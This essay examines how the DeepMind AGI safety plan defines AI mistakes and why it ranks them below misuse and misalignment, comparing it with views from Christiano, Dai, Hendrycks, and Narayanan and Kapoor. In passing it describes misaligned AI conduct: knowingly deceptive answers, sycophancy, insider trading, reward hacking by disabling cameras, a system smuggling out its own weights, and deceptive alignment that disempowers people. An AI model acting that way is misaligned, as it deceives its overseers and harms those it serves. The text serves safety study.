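# AI mistakes: how testing, monitoring and other standard engineering practices handle them, and why AGI safety work gives them low priority

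## What an AI mistake is, and what counts as severe harm

An AI mistake is harm that an AI system causes unknowingly and that neither its user nor its developer intended. Suppose an AI agent (a system that takes actions, rather than only answering as a chatbot does) runs a power grid and doesn't know that one transmission line is due for maintenance. The agent sends too much power down that line, which burns out and causes a power cut. The agent was trying to keep the grid working, as both the operator and the developer wanted.

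The example comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing the worst harms from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan defines AGI as a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It dates from April 2025 but is still current. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call it the best place to read their team's overall vision. The plan sets mistakes aside as a much less likely source of severe harm than misuse or misalignment. That judgement depends a good deal on how it defines "mistake" and "severe harm", both of which have narrower meanings in the plan than in ordinary speech.

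### Three conditions, and three neighbours

Shah and colleagues count a harmful output as a mistake when it meets three conditions. The AI system did not know that its outputs would lead to harmful consequences that the developer did not intend. The user did not ask for or intend those consequences. The sequence of outputs was short enough that society and technology around the system stayed roughly the same while it acted.

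Each condition separates mistakes from another kind of harm. If the grid agent had known that the line would burn out and had loaded it anyway, against its developer's wishes, that would be misalignment. If the operator had told it to burn out the line, that would be misuse. The condition about length excludes structural risks. For example, competing power companies might hand one decision after another to AI agents over twenty years, until no engineer is left who can run the grid by hand. If a long blackout followed, no single output would have caused it, and there would in principle have been plenty of time to change course.

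| Risk area | Who has bad intent | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A user deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | An assistant gives confident answers that survive human checking, though it knows they are wrong |
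| Mistake | Nobody | The AI system causes harm without knowing it, and neither user nor developer intended the harm | The grid agent overloads a line that needs maintenance |
| Structural risk | Nobody | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact over time and harm results, with no single one at fault | AI systems take over more and more political and economic decisions, and humanity gradually loses control |

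Shah and colleagues sort harms mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. They chose this criterion because they wanted to group harms that call for similar defences, and keeping out a malicious person takes different measures from containing a malicious AI system. Mistakes arise instead from the complexity of the real world, and structural risks from incentives and culture.

Sorting AI risks by intent groups them differently from the more familiar lists by subject. The first International AI Safety Report, a 2025 survey of the science, treats loss of control over AI as a single topic. Shah and colleagues class it as misuse if somebody deliberately sets an AI system loose, misalignment if the system gets loose against everybody's wishes, and a structural risk if people gradually let control slip away.

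Shah and colleagues also say that the four areas are "not a categorization". The areas overlap, and some harms may fit none of them. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This would be both misuse and misalignment. In such cases, they would start by combining the defences from each area.

The vocabulary is not settled, even inside Google DeepMind, and "accident" has several meanings. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which announced the plan, lists the same four areas but calls mistakes "accidents". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also uses "accidents", and its definition includes errors by the people who build a system, such as coding errors and inadequate testing. Its example is Mariner 1, a spacecraft lost because of a single missing hyphen. "Concrete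 Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper, used the word even more broadly, for any unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real-world AI system, according to the summary in *Astra* (2026). Poor design includes rewarding a system for the wrong thing during training, and harms with that origin are now mostly classed as misalignment.

### What it means for an AI system to "know"

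The distinction between a mistake and misalignment depends on the word "know", and it is not clear what it means for software to know something. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by asking where the reason for the harm lies.

An intrinsic reason lies in the AI system or its training, and the system could in principle predict it. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. In the paper's example, a user at a funeral asks an assistant for something funny without mentioning the funeral, and the assistant tells a joke about death that would usually be well received. The harm depends on the setting, which the assistant didn't know about, so the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake. If the assistant had told the joke because it learned in training that shocking people earns high ratings, the reason would be intrinsic and the joke would be misalignment.

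This is a very generous notion of knowledge, and Shah and colleagues say as much. A model need not be able to put a reason into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to pick the reason out. The human parallel is an unconscious bias, which shapes what a person does though the person may be unable to report it. Under this definition the following are all misalignment:

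- A system for judging loan applications rejects applicants from minority groups disproportionately often, because some part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status.
- An assistant praises an argument when the user likes it and criticises the same argument when the user does not, because the people who rated its answers in training preferred to hear their own views.
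- A stock-trading system has come to "honestly believe" that its insider trading was legitimate, because training rewarded it for making money and punished it only when it was caught.

"Bad intent" is shorthand here that includes a learned habit the developer would not endorse, so the term can apply to the loan system even without malice.

On this account, misalignment is a property of the model, so for any given input, an examiner who fully understood the model could find it by looking at the model alone. To find a mistake, the examiner also has to look at the environment where the system operates. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system asked to design a new chemical compound, which turns out to have destructive properties that nobody foresaw, like ice-nine, the fictional substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. An overseer who learned everything the system knew about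 its design could still approve it, because the danger is in the compound and the system didn't know about it.

### Missing information and missing ability

In the grid agent and funeral joke examples, the AI system lacked a relevant fact. The same can happen in medicine. Shah and colleagues point out that practitioners often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital record may make bad decisions. *Understanding the Family Context* reports interviews with parents and staff of neonatal intensive care units. Staff relied on spoken handovers to learn about a baby's family because the written notes were inconsistent and could be in any of 17 different places, many of them specific to one profession. Software reading the chart would have the same trouble with the notes, but without the spoken handovers to make up for it.

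*Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* describes a simulation in which an AI system was to guide the treatment of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The system could recite the treatment guidelines correctly, but it failed because it lacked context. It could not question whether a surprising potassium reading was genuine or came from a damaged blood sample, and it could not recognise the value of a parent's remark about how the child normally behaves.

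Sometimes the gap is within the AI system itself. A system may break a large problem into smaller ones and solve each separately, and the part solving a smaller problem may lack the goals and constraints that apply to the whole. The part that assembles the answer may also lack information about how the pieces were produced. Shah and colleagues compare this to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, where upper management did not take concerns from lower down seriously enough.

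Other mistakes come from a lack of ability. In May 2024, shortly after Google launched AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, one of them recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The advice came from an internet forum, and Google's own account, *AI Overviews*, attributes such answers to sarcastic or trolling forum posts. The system had the full text but failed to recognize the joke. Shah and colleagues give this as their present-day example of a mistake, although the boundary with misalignment is less clear in such cases because the cause is harder to locate outside the model.

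### Where severe harm begins

The DeepMind plan covers only severe harm, which Shah and colleagues define as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Existential risks, which would permanently destroy humanity, clearly count, and harms that happen regularly do not. They leave the cases in between open. A self-driving car that crashes and kills its passengers has not caused severe harm in this sense, because cars with human drivers regularly crash fatally. The burnt-out power line would not count either, for the same reason, unless the power cut grew into something far outside ordinary experience.

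The line limits the scope of the plan, and Shah and colleagues say that the risks below it are important too. They decline to say exactly where the line falls between the two ends. They write that society, rather than Google DeepMind, should decide this based on society's tolerance for risk and idea of what harm is.

Others have set numerical thresholds for similar kinds of harm, and these differ widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy of a rival laboratory, also uses the term "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on large AI developers, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed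 in the law, such as one in which a model gives expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons. The two financial thresholds differ by a factor of at least a hundred. An accident that killed 200 people could meet California's casualty threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's.

### "Observe and mitigate", or precaution

The threshold matters because risks on either side of it call for different strategies. For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend an "observe and mitigate" strategy. A developer releases a technology in progressively wider stages, watches for problems through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults), and adds stricter measures to address the problems that appear. Some precautions are sensible from the start, but most safety progress comes from what people learn once the technology is in use. Developers hold back on stricter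 measures at first because rules made too early can cost a lot and prevent little harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of American airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

Google's handling of the pizza advice is an example of the strategy. Before launch, the company tested the summaries on typical queries and a share of real search traffic, and had staff try to provoke bad answers. Millions of users then entered queries the testers had not thought of. Google looked for patterns in the failures and, within weeks, made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on forum posts as sources of advice. The harm from learning this way was some embarrassment and, at worst, a ruined meal.

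Nobody can learn that way from a disaster that happens once. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A small trial with close monitoring would not have helped, so they had to rule the possibility out by calculation before the first test. Precaution in this sense means acting before there is any incident to learn from. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes a similar approach. It lists capability levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and the company checks a new frontier model against them before its first general release. The framework now also has a lower tier of thresholds, with lighter obligations, for harm that is "significant but not severe".

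Precautions designed before a danger appears rest on thin evidence, so they are more likely to be useless or harmful. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. As a compromise, their plan is to work now on risks from capabilities that are already foreseeable and defer the more speculative ones. This is safe only if AI capabilities do not jump ahead without warning, which Shah and colleagues state as an assumption.

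### Some terms from safety engineering

Safety engineers work to prevent accidents in things like aircraft, power stations and medical devices. They work out what could go wrong and why, design a countermeasure for each danger, and then gather evidence that the countermeasures work. A few of their terms are also useful for AI systems.

A hazard is a condition in which an accident can happen. A wet kitchen floor is a hazard, even though most people cross it without falling. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that is going too fast along a pavement and failing to recognise pedestrians, a hazard that hurts no one unless somebody steps in front of the robot.

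A failure occurs when a part does not do its job, as when a smoke alarm stays silent because its battery is flat. The failure rate is how often that happens, per use or per hour of operation. A car that fails to start once in 200 tries has a failure rate of 0.5 per cent per use. For a machine that runs all the time, engineers often use the inverse, the mean time between failures. A refrigerator that breaks down once every 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, has a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour.

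A low failure rate and safety are different things. The chapter illustrates this with safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and cause a worse explosion. A valve that lets gas out in time can make even a thin-walled tank safe. Accidents can also happen when every part works as specified, because the parts interact in a way that nobody expected or the designers were wrong about the surroundings.

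Redundancy means having a second part that does the job if the first one fails, like setting two alarm clocks before an early flight. If each clock fails on one morning in 100, and no single fault can stop both, the traveller oversleeps on one morning in 10,000.

Finally, an adversary is a person or AI system that looks for the weak point in a defence and targets it. The wind may occasionally blow open a back door with a loose latch, but a burglar tries every door until he finds that one. The owner can't estimate how long a burglar would need from how often the wind has opened the door.

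## The argument for giving mistakes low priority, and who ranks them higher

Shah and colleagues give their reasons for setting mistakes aside in a few paragraphs, some in the paper's summary and some in its body. Put in order, the reasons make up an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Severe harm is a very high bar. Most accidents, including fatal ones, fall below it.
2. When no adversary is involved, standard safety engineering, such as testing, can reduce risk drastically. It should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones.
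3. Standard safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.
4. Where there are adversaries, people build defences to withstand deliberate attack. Those defences should also stop harm from mistakes.
5. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, and many people are already working to make AI systems more capable.
6. Therefore extra safety effort does more good on misuse and misalignment.

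The argument is that places where a mistake could cause severe harm already have safeguards against it, whether or not adversaries are a major concern there. A bank's payment system has to withstand thieves, so it should also withstand an honest error by an AI agent. Thieves are a smaller worry at a chemical plant, but such plants have had safety engineers for decades.

Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to stay under control "as long as we continue to apply" safety engineering to AI systems too. Much of the disagreement is about whether companies will apply it.

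### Which premises evidence could test

The argument depends heavily on its high bar for severe harm, which is a definition that no evidence could refute. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the record on human mistakes looks good partly because the bar is so high. Airliner crashes and ferry sinkings have often killed more than 50 people, the casualty threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. By that threshold, severe harm from human mistakes would not be extremely unlikely.

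Comparing an industry's accident rates before and after it adopted a standard practice gives evidence of whether the practice drastically reduces risk, provided that not much else changed at the same time. But accident rates from human work can't show that the practice would also reduce risk from AI. To test that, researchers would need to run AI systems with and without the practice and compare the harm.

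The claim about severe harm from human mistakes is also empirical but harder to test, because there are few statistics on disasters that have never happened. The best substitute is probably the record of near misses, in which a mistake got past most safeguards and only the last one, or luck, stopped it.

Researchers would have to check each defence separately to test the claim about defences against adversaries. A bank's transfer limit stops both a thief and a clerk who types three extra zeros, but a password stops only the thief, because the clerk has one. Like the clerk, the grid agent that overloads a power line has authorised access, because its operator gave it the controls.

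A mistake is a harm that the AI system did not know it would cause, so it is nearly true by definition that mistakes come from missing capability or information. Researchers can measure whether more capable systems make fewer mistakes. They could also roughly count the people who work on capability, but that count would not show how many of them work on the mistakes that could cause severe harm.

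Comparing likelihoods is not enough to support a conclusion about how to allocate effort. The conclusion also depends on how much an additional person could achieve on each problem, which can only be roughly estimated because nobody can observe it directly.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises an objection to applying standard practices to AI. Software safety engineering relies on a control structure that people programmed explicitly, so an engineer can read the program and trace what it will do in a given case. A modern AI system learns its control structure in training and stores it in weights that nobody can read this way, so the usual methods apply only in part.

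The objection is strong against methods that depend on reading the program, but weaker against methods that treat a component as unpredictable and limit what it can do. Safety engineers have always had to work this way with human operators, whose brains they can't read either, and Shah and colleagues themselves compare AI mistakes to human ones.

### The four mitigations

Shah and colleagues don't propose to ignore mistakes. They list four ways to reduce them:

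- Make AI systems more capable. A system that knows more and reasons better should make fewer mistakes.
- Keep AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes. There are few settings in which a small number of actions, with no adversary involved, could plausibly cause severe harm, so society could simply ban AI systems from them. The leaders of the United States and China have affirmed, for example, that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
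- Use shields. A shield is a separate component that checks each action and blocks the unsafe ones before they take effect. An AI system that cools data centres used this approach, among others, to stay within safe operating limits.
- Deploy in stages. The developer trains the system to be robust, tests it in many settings, and raises the stakes as it finds and fixes problems. Developers of self-driving cars work this way.

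Developers pursue the first of these anyway, because more capable systems sell better. The other three are for cases where someone needs more assurance that severe harm won't occur. All three slow a developer down or restrict what it can sell, so competition makes them harder to keep up. Shah and colleagues name military applications as a setting where competitive pressure could lead people to deploy AI despite the risks. Military applications are also among the settings where a ban would be most useful.

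### How a real risk can deserve little extra effort

The most serious risk isn't always the one where another researcher would help most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that misalignment has a 2 per cent chance of causing severe harm over some period and mistakes have a 1 per cent chance. Five hundred people work on preventing misalignment, while 10,000 work on preventing mistakes because every company that sells AI systems wants them to get things right. On both problems, people make the easy improvements first, so each doubling of the workforce removes only a tenth of the remaining risk. A funder can pay for 500 more people.

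If the recruits work on misalignment, that workforce doubles, and the risk falls from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent. If they work on mistakes, that workforce grows by a twentieth, and the risk falls from 1 per cent to about 0.993 per cent, so the recruits reduce risk about 27 times as much by working on misalignment.

Misalignment's greater likelihood of causing harm accounts for only a factor of two. The remaining factor, between 13 and 14, comes from the number of people already working on mistakes. With these numbers, the funder should assign the recruits to misalignment unless mistakes are more than 13 times as likely as misalignment to cause severe harm. The funder could find a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe alarming and still make that choice.

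The result depends on the assumption that all 10,000 people are reducing the chance of severe harm. Suppose instead that nearly all of them work on errors that annoy customers, that this work does nothing to prevent rare disasters, and that only 200 people work on mistakes that could be catastrophic. The funder can add the 500 recruits to those 200. The other invented numbers in the table are the same.

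| Where the 500 recruits go | People already doing relevant work | Risk before | Risk after | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 500 | 2% | 1.80% | 0.20 |
| Mistakes, if all existing work counts | 10,000 | 1% | 0.993% | 0.007 |
| Mistakes, if 200 people's work counts | 200 | 1% | 0.83% | 0.17 |
| Mistakes, if 100 people's work counts | 100 | 1% | 0.76% | 0.24 |

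With 200 people doing relevant work, the two options are almost equally good. If there are fewer than about 150, mistakes are the better choice, even though they are only half as likely as misalignment to cause severe harm.

Commercial incentives may lead companies to neglect rare disasters. A company loses customers if its assistant gets train times wrong every week. It gains much less from removing a failure that happens once in ten million runs, which most customers will never see. The harm from such a failure may fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Bankruptcy also limits what the company can lose. A firm worth $10 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for only a fiftieth of it. Economists call costs that fall on outsiders externalities, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing them.

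Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe similar pressure on companies that deploy AI systems. These companies may cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, such as limits on a system's permissions. The passage is about loss of control, but such limits would also contain a mistake. Shah and colleagues also worry about competition, and call for shared standards to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety".

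Work on everyday errors might also help with rare ones. A model that understands chemistry better will give better homework answers, and may also be more likely to notice that a new compound is dangerous. The case for low priority is therefore strongest if common and catastrophic mistakes have the same causes. The work that thousands of people do on capability would be much less relevant to catastrophic mistakes whose causes nobody meets in ordinary use.

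### An older version: trying and succeeding

The idea of treating an AI system's errors as a separate and less urgent problem is older than the DeepMind plan. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He gives the example of an assistant that goes to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Under this definition the assistant is aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wants even though it was wrong about what that was.

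An aligned system in this sense can misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a bad side effect. It can even build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano admitted that a broader definition would also be defensible, but he preferred the narrow one because a broader one would include many problems that he thought were "much less urgent" and likely to need totally different techniques.

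The DeepMind plan makes the same two points but draws the line between mistakes and misalignment differently. Christiano classifies a failure by what the system is trying to do, while Shah and colleagues classify it by whether the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training. Suppose a stock-trading system has come to believe sincerely that its insider trading is legitimate. Christiano might count it as aligned but mistaken, since he allows that aligned systems can make moral errors, but the plan counts it as misaligned. The plan therefore puts some of the more worrying errors in the high-priority category, which makes it easier to give low priority to the mistakes that remain.

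Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind plan, wrote an influential comment on Christiano's post. He read it as dividing the problem into motivation (building a system that tries to do what people want) and competence (making it good enough to succeed). At the time, researchers usually divided the problem into definition (specifying exactly what good behaviour is) and optimisation (then building a system that maximises it).

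Shah preferred the new division partly because small errors seemed less dangerous under it. If a powerful system maximises a slightly wrong specification, the outcome can be very bad. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once somebody optimises for it. Shah wrote that a well-motivated system that lacks competence could certainly make mistakes, but would probably cause "small problems, not big ones" and seemed much less likely to cause human extinction. He noted Christiano's exception, a well-meaning system that builds an unaligned successor.

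Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, liked the division but objected to the ranking that came with it. He thought the division moved some crucial and urgent problems from "alignment" to "competence", where they would look less important. These included helping people understand their own values better and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems.

Dai also worried about systems that sincerely try to help. They might give people new powers faster than people's moral thinking could adapt, develop entertainment that people can't resist, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

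Christiano conceded that it is bad to use a definition to implicitly change research priorities, and that he shouldn't have included the remark about urgency. He still thought the distinction was useful, but he no longer claimed that alignment should obviously come before the problems Dai had listed.

Shah defended the ranking by arguing that a well-motivated system could easily realise that it should help people work out their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they had. Dai replied that the system would need some idea of those values to know which actions are high-impact, and that if it were very uncertain about them, almost any action could turn out to be an irreversible loss by some standard.

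Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, later added that a well-intentioned mistake could be a sophisticated plan with catastrophic results. Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but asked for an argument that it was likely. Kosoy answered that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if the stakes are high and finding a solution may take longer than the time available.

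Nobody in this exchange had data, and it did not settle how likely a catastrophic mistake is. Dai's examples fall into different DeepMind categories. New forms of entertainment would do damage over years, so they would be a structural risk, which the plan also leaves out. A single persuasive but false argument could do harm quickly and could count as a mistake. Dai's objection shows that a problem's category is a poor guide to its urgency. Judging urgency still requires estimating how likely the harm is and how much people can do about it.

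### Agreement from a critic of the plan

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, doubts much of the DeepMind plan. He has almost no hope that its approach to overseeing systems smarter than people will work, and he questions its assumption that capabilities will grow without sudden jumps. But he agrees with its treatment of mistakes and goes slightly further, relying on ordinary practices in general rather than only standard engineering practices. He argues that fixing mistakes is what intelligence is for, and that with no intelligent adversary in the way, people can use their own intelligence and the AI system's to fix them like any other problem.

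His agreement carries some weight because he is so critical elsewhere, though he gives only a brief argument and no evidence. The argument works best for mistakes that someone notices in time, because a system can't help fix a problem that neither it nor its users have recognised. His worry about sudden jumps applies here too. If a new model is much more capable than the last one, its first serious mistake may be of a kind nobody has had a chance to learn from.

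Mowshowitz also finds gaps in the four risk areas, which he describes as a taxonomy of fault. An AI system may do exactly what a person intended when the intention was a mistake. The plan has no obvious place for such cases, and he suggests adding human mistakes alongside AI mistakes. His other example is a person who defers more and more to an AI system's advice and ends up with less control over their own life, even if no single piece of advice is wrong. Shah and colleagues would class this as a structural risk, but Mowshowitz thinks their description of structural risks, which concerns many interacting parties, doesn't fit one person and one assistant well.

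### When accidents were the central subject

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made accidents, in their broad sense of the word, the main topic. They illustrate five research problems with a robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its cameras.
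- Scalable oversight: the robot has to learn which stray objects to throw away, though it can rarely ask people whether they have lost anything.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot uses habits that it learned in offices on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Much of the fall in the ranking of accidents comes from a change of labels, and it doesn't show that researchers once thought mistakes were the main danger and later changed their minds. The first two problems come from giving the system the wrong objective, so they would now be called misalignment. Oversight is central to researchers' work on misalignment. Only the last two problems, in which the system may have the right objective but lacks experience, are close to mistakes in the current sense, and even they overlap with misalignment.

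The labels for AI risks changed gradually. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) divides the risks into accidents, misuse and structure. The DeepMind plan, which Allan Dafoe also co-wrote, has four areas. It gives misalignment its own area and uses "mistakes" for a much smaller group of accidents.

Amodei and colleagues differed from the later plan on methods, however. They accepted that accidents arise in almost any engineering discipline but thought AI might need research of its own. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but can't list everything else it might damage. So they looked for a general way to discourage side effects, such as a penalty for changing the environment.

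Simple versions of the penalty fail. If the designer penalizes the robot whenever the room differs from its starting state, the robot will try to stop other people from changing the room too. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always safe. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

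Another idea was to penalise influence, measured as how much information an agent's actions can pass into its surroundings. By this measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. These difficulties show why it is hard to replace knowledge of a particular setting with a general rule, which is a problem for AI systems that work in many settings. They don't show that standard engineering fails, since an engineer could put a guard over that particular button.

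Amodei and colleagues also expected accidents to matter more as AI systems gained autonomy. A speech recogniser that mishears a word can do little harm, while a system that runs an industrial process may do damage before anyone can correct its mistake. Shah and colleagues agree that the potential harm from mistakes grows as systems act more in the world but, unlike Amodei and colleagues, they expect existing safeguards to keep up.

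### Whether organisations keep up their safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues rank accidents higher in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They name organisational risks as one of four main sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, AI races and rogue AIs. This category covers catastrophic accidents that result from poor safety within organisations.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with the DeepMind plan less than the two lists suggest. They also think that good practice works, since they say a rigorous safety culture can make accidents less likely, but they are less willing to assume that organisations will follow it. They also include accidents caused by an organisation's staff, which are not AI mistakes by the plan's definition. For example, if engineers release the wrong model by accident, the problem is organisational even if the model does nothing unexpected.

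*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the categories of the 2016 paper with real cases, and provides some evidence on whether organisations follow good practice. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk. A human operator was on board to intervene but was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and gave the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause.

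In a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, too, a safeguard existed but failed because of how people used it. The car's driving system did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, so it neither braked nor gave a warning. The driver could have taken over but had come to rely on the system. Investigators found that the system's method of checking the driver's attention, through the steering wheel, was not effective.

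The third case had a better outcome because doctors' caution acted as a safeguard. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an IBM system meant to recommend treatments. Privacy laws kept the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug led doctors to revise their advice on lung cancer, the system didn't adapt, because the trial results included only four lung cancer patients. Doctors never had the confidence to use it on actual patients, and the programme shut down.

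Raji and Dobbe chose these cases to match the categories they were examining, so they can't show how often poor safety culture is to blame. Each of the two crashes killed one person, which is far below the bar for severe harm. The cases are better evidence about the condition in the DeepMind argument. Standard practices reduce risk if people apply them, but a company under pressure to catch up with its rivals may adopt them on paper without following them.

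### Other ways to divide the field

Some later surveys classify mistakes differently, without saying whether they deserve more or less effort. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both reliability problems and loss of control, so mistakes and misalignment share a category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has separate chapters for misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and discusses accidents elsewhere, together with race dynamics, indifference and failures of collective action. Grouped this way, accidents look more like something that can make any other risk worse than like a separate category alongside misuse and misalignment.

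The 2026 International AI Safety Report treats reliability as a present problem. AI systems still invent information, write faulty code and give misleading medical advice. No combination of current methods eliminates these failures, according to a summary on a law blog, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Agents could make the problem worse because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some failures, such as invented facts, have become less common.

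These findings don't directly contradict the DeepMind argument. Safety engineers don't need to eliminate a component's failures if other safeguards catch them, and most of these failures are far from severe. But the findings do suggest that those safeguards will remain necessary, since more capable models still make errors, though fewer of them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give mistakes higher priority than AGI safety work does. They expect AI to develop and spread like other technologies, and they are sceptical of work on catastrophic misalignment. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay of the same name, they think the usual view of alignment wrongly assumes that people will let AI systems act on their own where the stakes are high. They would treat AI safety like cybersecurity, where people keep finding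 and fixing particular weaknesses without expecting a final solution. They also stress that safety works differently across industries such as aviation and self-driving cars.

Narayanan and Kapoor think accidents with otherwise harmless AI applications are better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power. Accidents at power plants harmed the people nearby, and many countries saw a strong public backlash. This partly answers the worry about externalities, since companies and governments have reason to prevent harm that their customers and voters will blame them for. The answer is less convincing for harm spread across the world, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their discussion.

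Narayanan and Kapoor may thus trust standard safety practices as much as Shah and colleagues do and still give accidents a larger share of attention, because the two groups differ on how likely catastrophic misalignment is. AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues, among other things, against grouping some risks together as "speculative" and then giving the whole group low priority. Christiano accepted a similar point about alignment and competence in 2018.

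### Where AI companies stand in 2026

Google DeepMind's safety team still stood by the 2025 plan in July 2026. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah, who heads the company's AGI safety and alignment work, still called catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He expected to be able to anticipate problems and work on them step by step. He thought the bigger challenge was carrying out the safety work within the competing constraints of a leading AI company.

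That last remark also matters for mistakes, because the argument for giving them low priority relies on companies to carry out testing, staged release and other familiar measures, which compete for the same time and money. If even the work that a safety team considers most urgent is hard to get done, a company might also neglect routine measures.

The leading companies' safety frameworks, which describe how each company will manage the risks of more capable models, give mistakes little attention. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Many of these frameworks, including Google's, use thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

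Capability thresholds are a poor way to find mistakes. A standard argument that a model is safe from misuse is that it isn't capable enough to help with an attack. A model that knows too little chemistry to help a terrorist passes that test, but the same ignorance could lead it to approve a dangerous change at a chemical plant. Product teams look for errors separately, as Google's did before it launched AI summaries in its search engine. But a company could fully comply with a framework based on dangerous capabilities without ever estimating the chance that one of its models will cause severe harm by mistake.

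## Telling a mistake from misalignment

The argument for giving mistakes low priority relies on a comparison with misalignment, so it requires a way to tell the two apart. Shah and colleagues distinguish them by whether the reason for the harm is intrinsic or extrinsic. This test works well for the joke at the funeral but is harder to apply to most errors that AI systems make.

### How much counts as knowing

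Shah and colleagues divide intrinsic reasons into faulty input to training, such as bad data or a reward for the wrong behaviour, and flawed cognition, meaning beliefs, goals or habits that the model acquired in some other way. Both groups are broad, and many errors also have a cause outside the model. Suppose a route planner sends a lorry towards a bridge that closed last week. This is a mistake because the planner had no information about the closure, but it is also misalignment because the planner learned in training to answer without checking for closures. The definition doesn't settle which cause counts when both were necessary for the harm.

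It is also unclear what a probe would have to find in the model. It might have to find some sign that the output is false or harmful, or, on a broader reading, just whatever feature drove the output. The example of the biased loan system fits only the broader reading, because the system tracks an applicant's protected status but may contain no sign that rejecting the applicant is wrong.

If misalignment is read broadly, "mistake" covers little more than errors a system makes because nobody gave it the relevant facts. Flattery, careless code and many invented citations would count as misalignment, though most users would call them mistakes. The plan's methods for overseeing misaligned systems would therefore apply to these errors. However, few everyday errors resemble what Shah and colleagues worry about most, which is deceptive alignment, where a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal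 of its own and disempowers people to achieve it.

### The pizza advice

Shah and colleagues' own present-day example of a mistake, the advice to put glue on pizza, seems to fail the broad test. The forum post was in the system's input, so the system was not missing any text. The output came from the system's own tendency to treat a relevant post as sincere advice.

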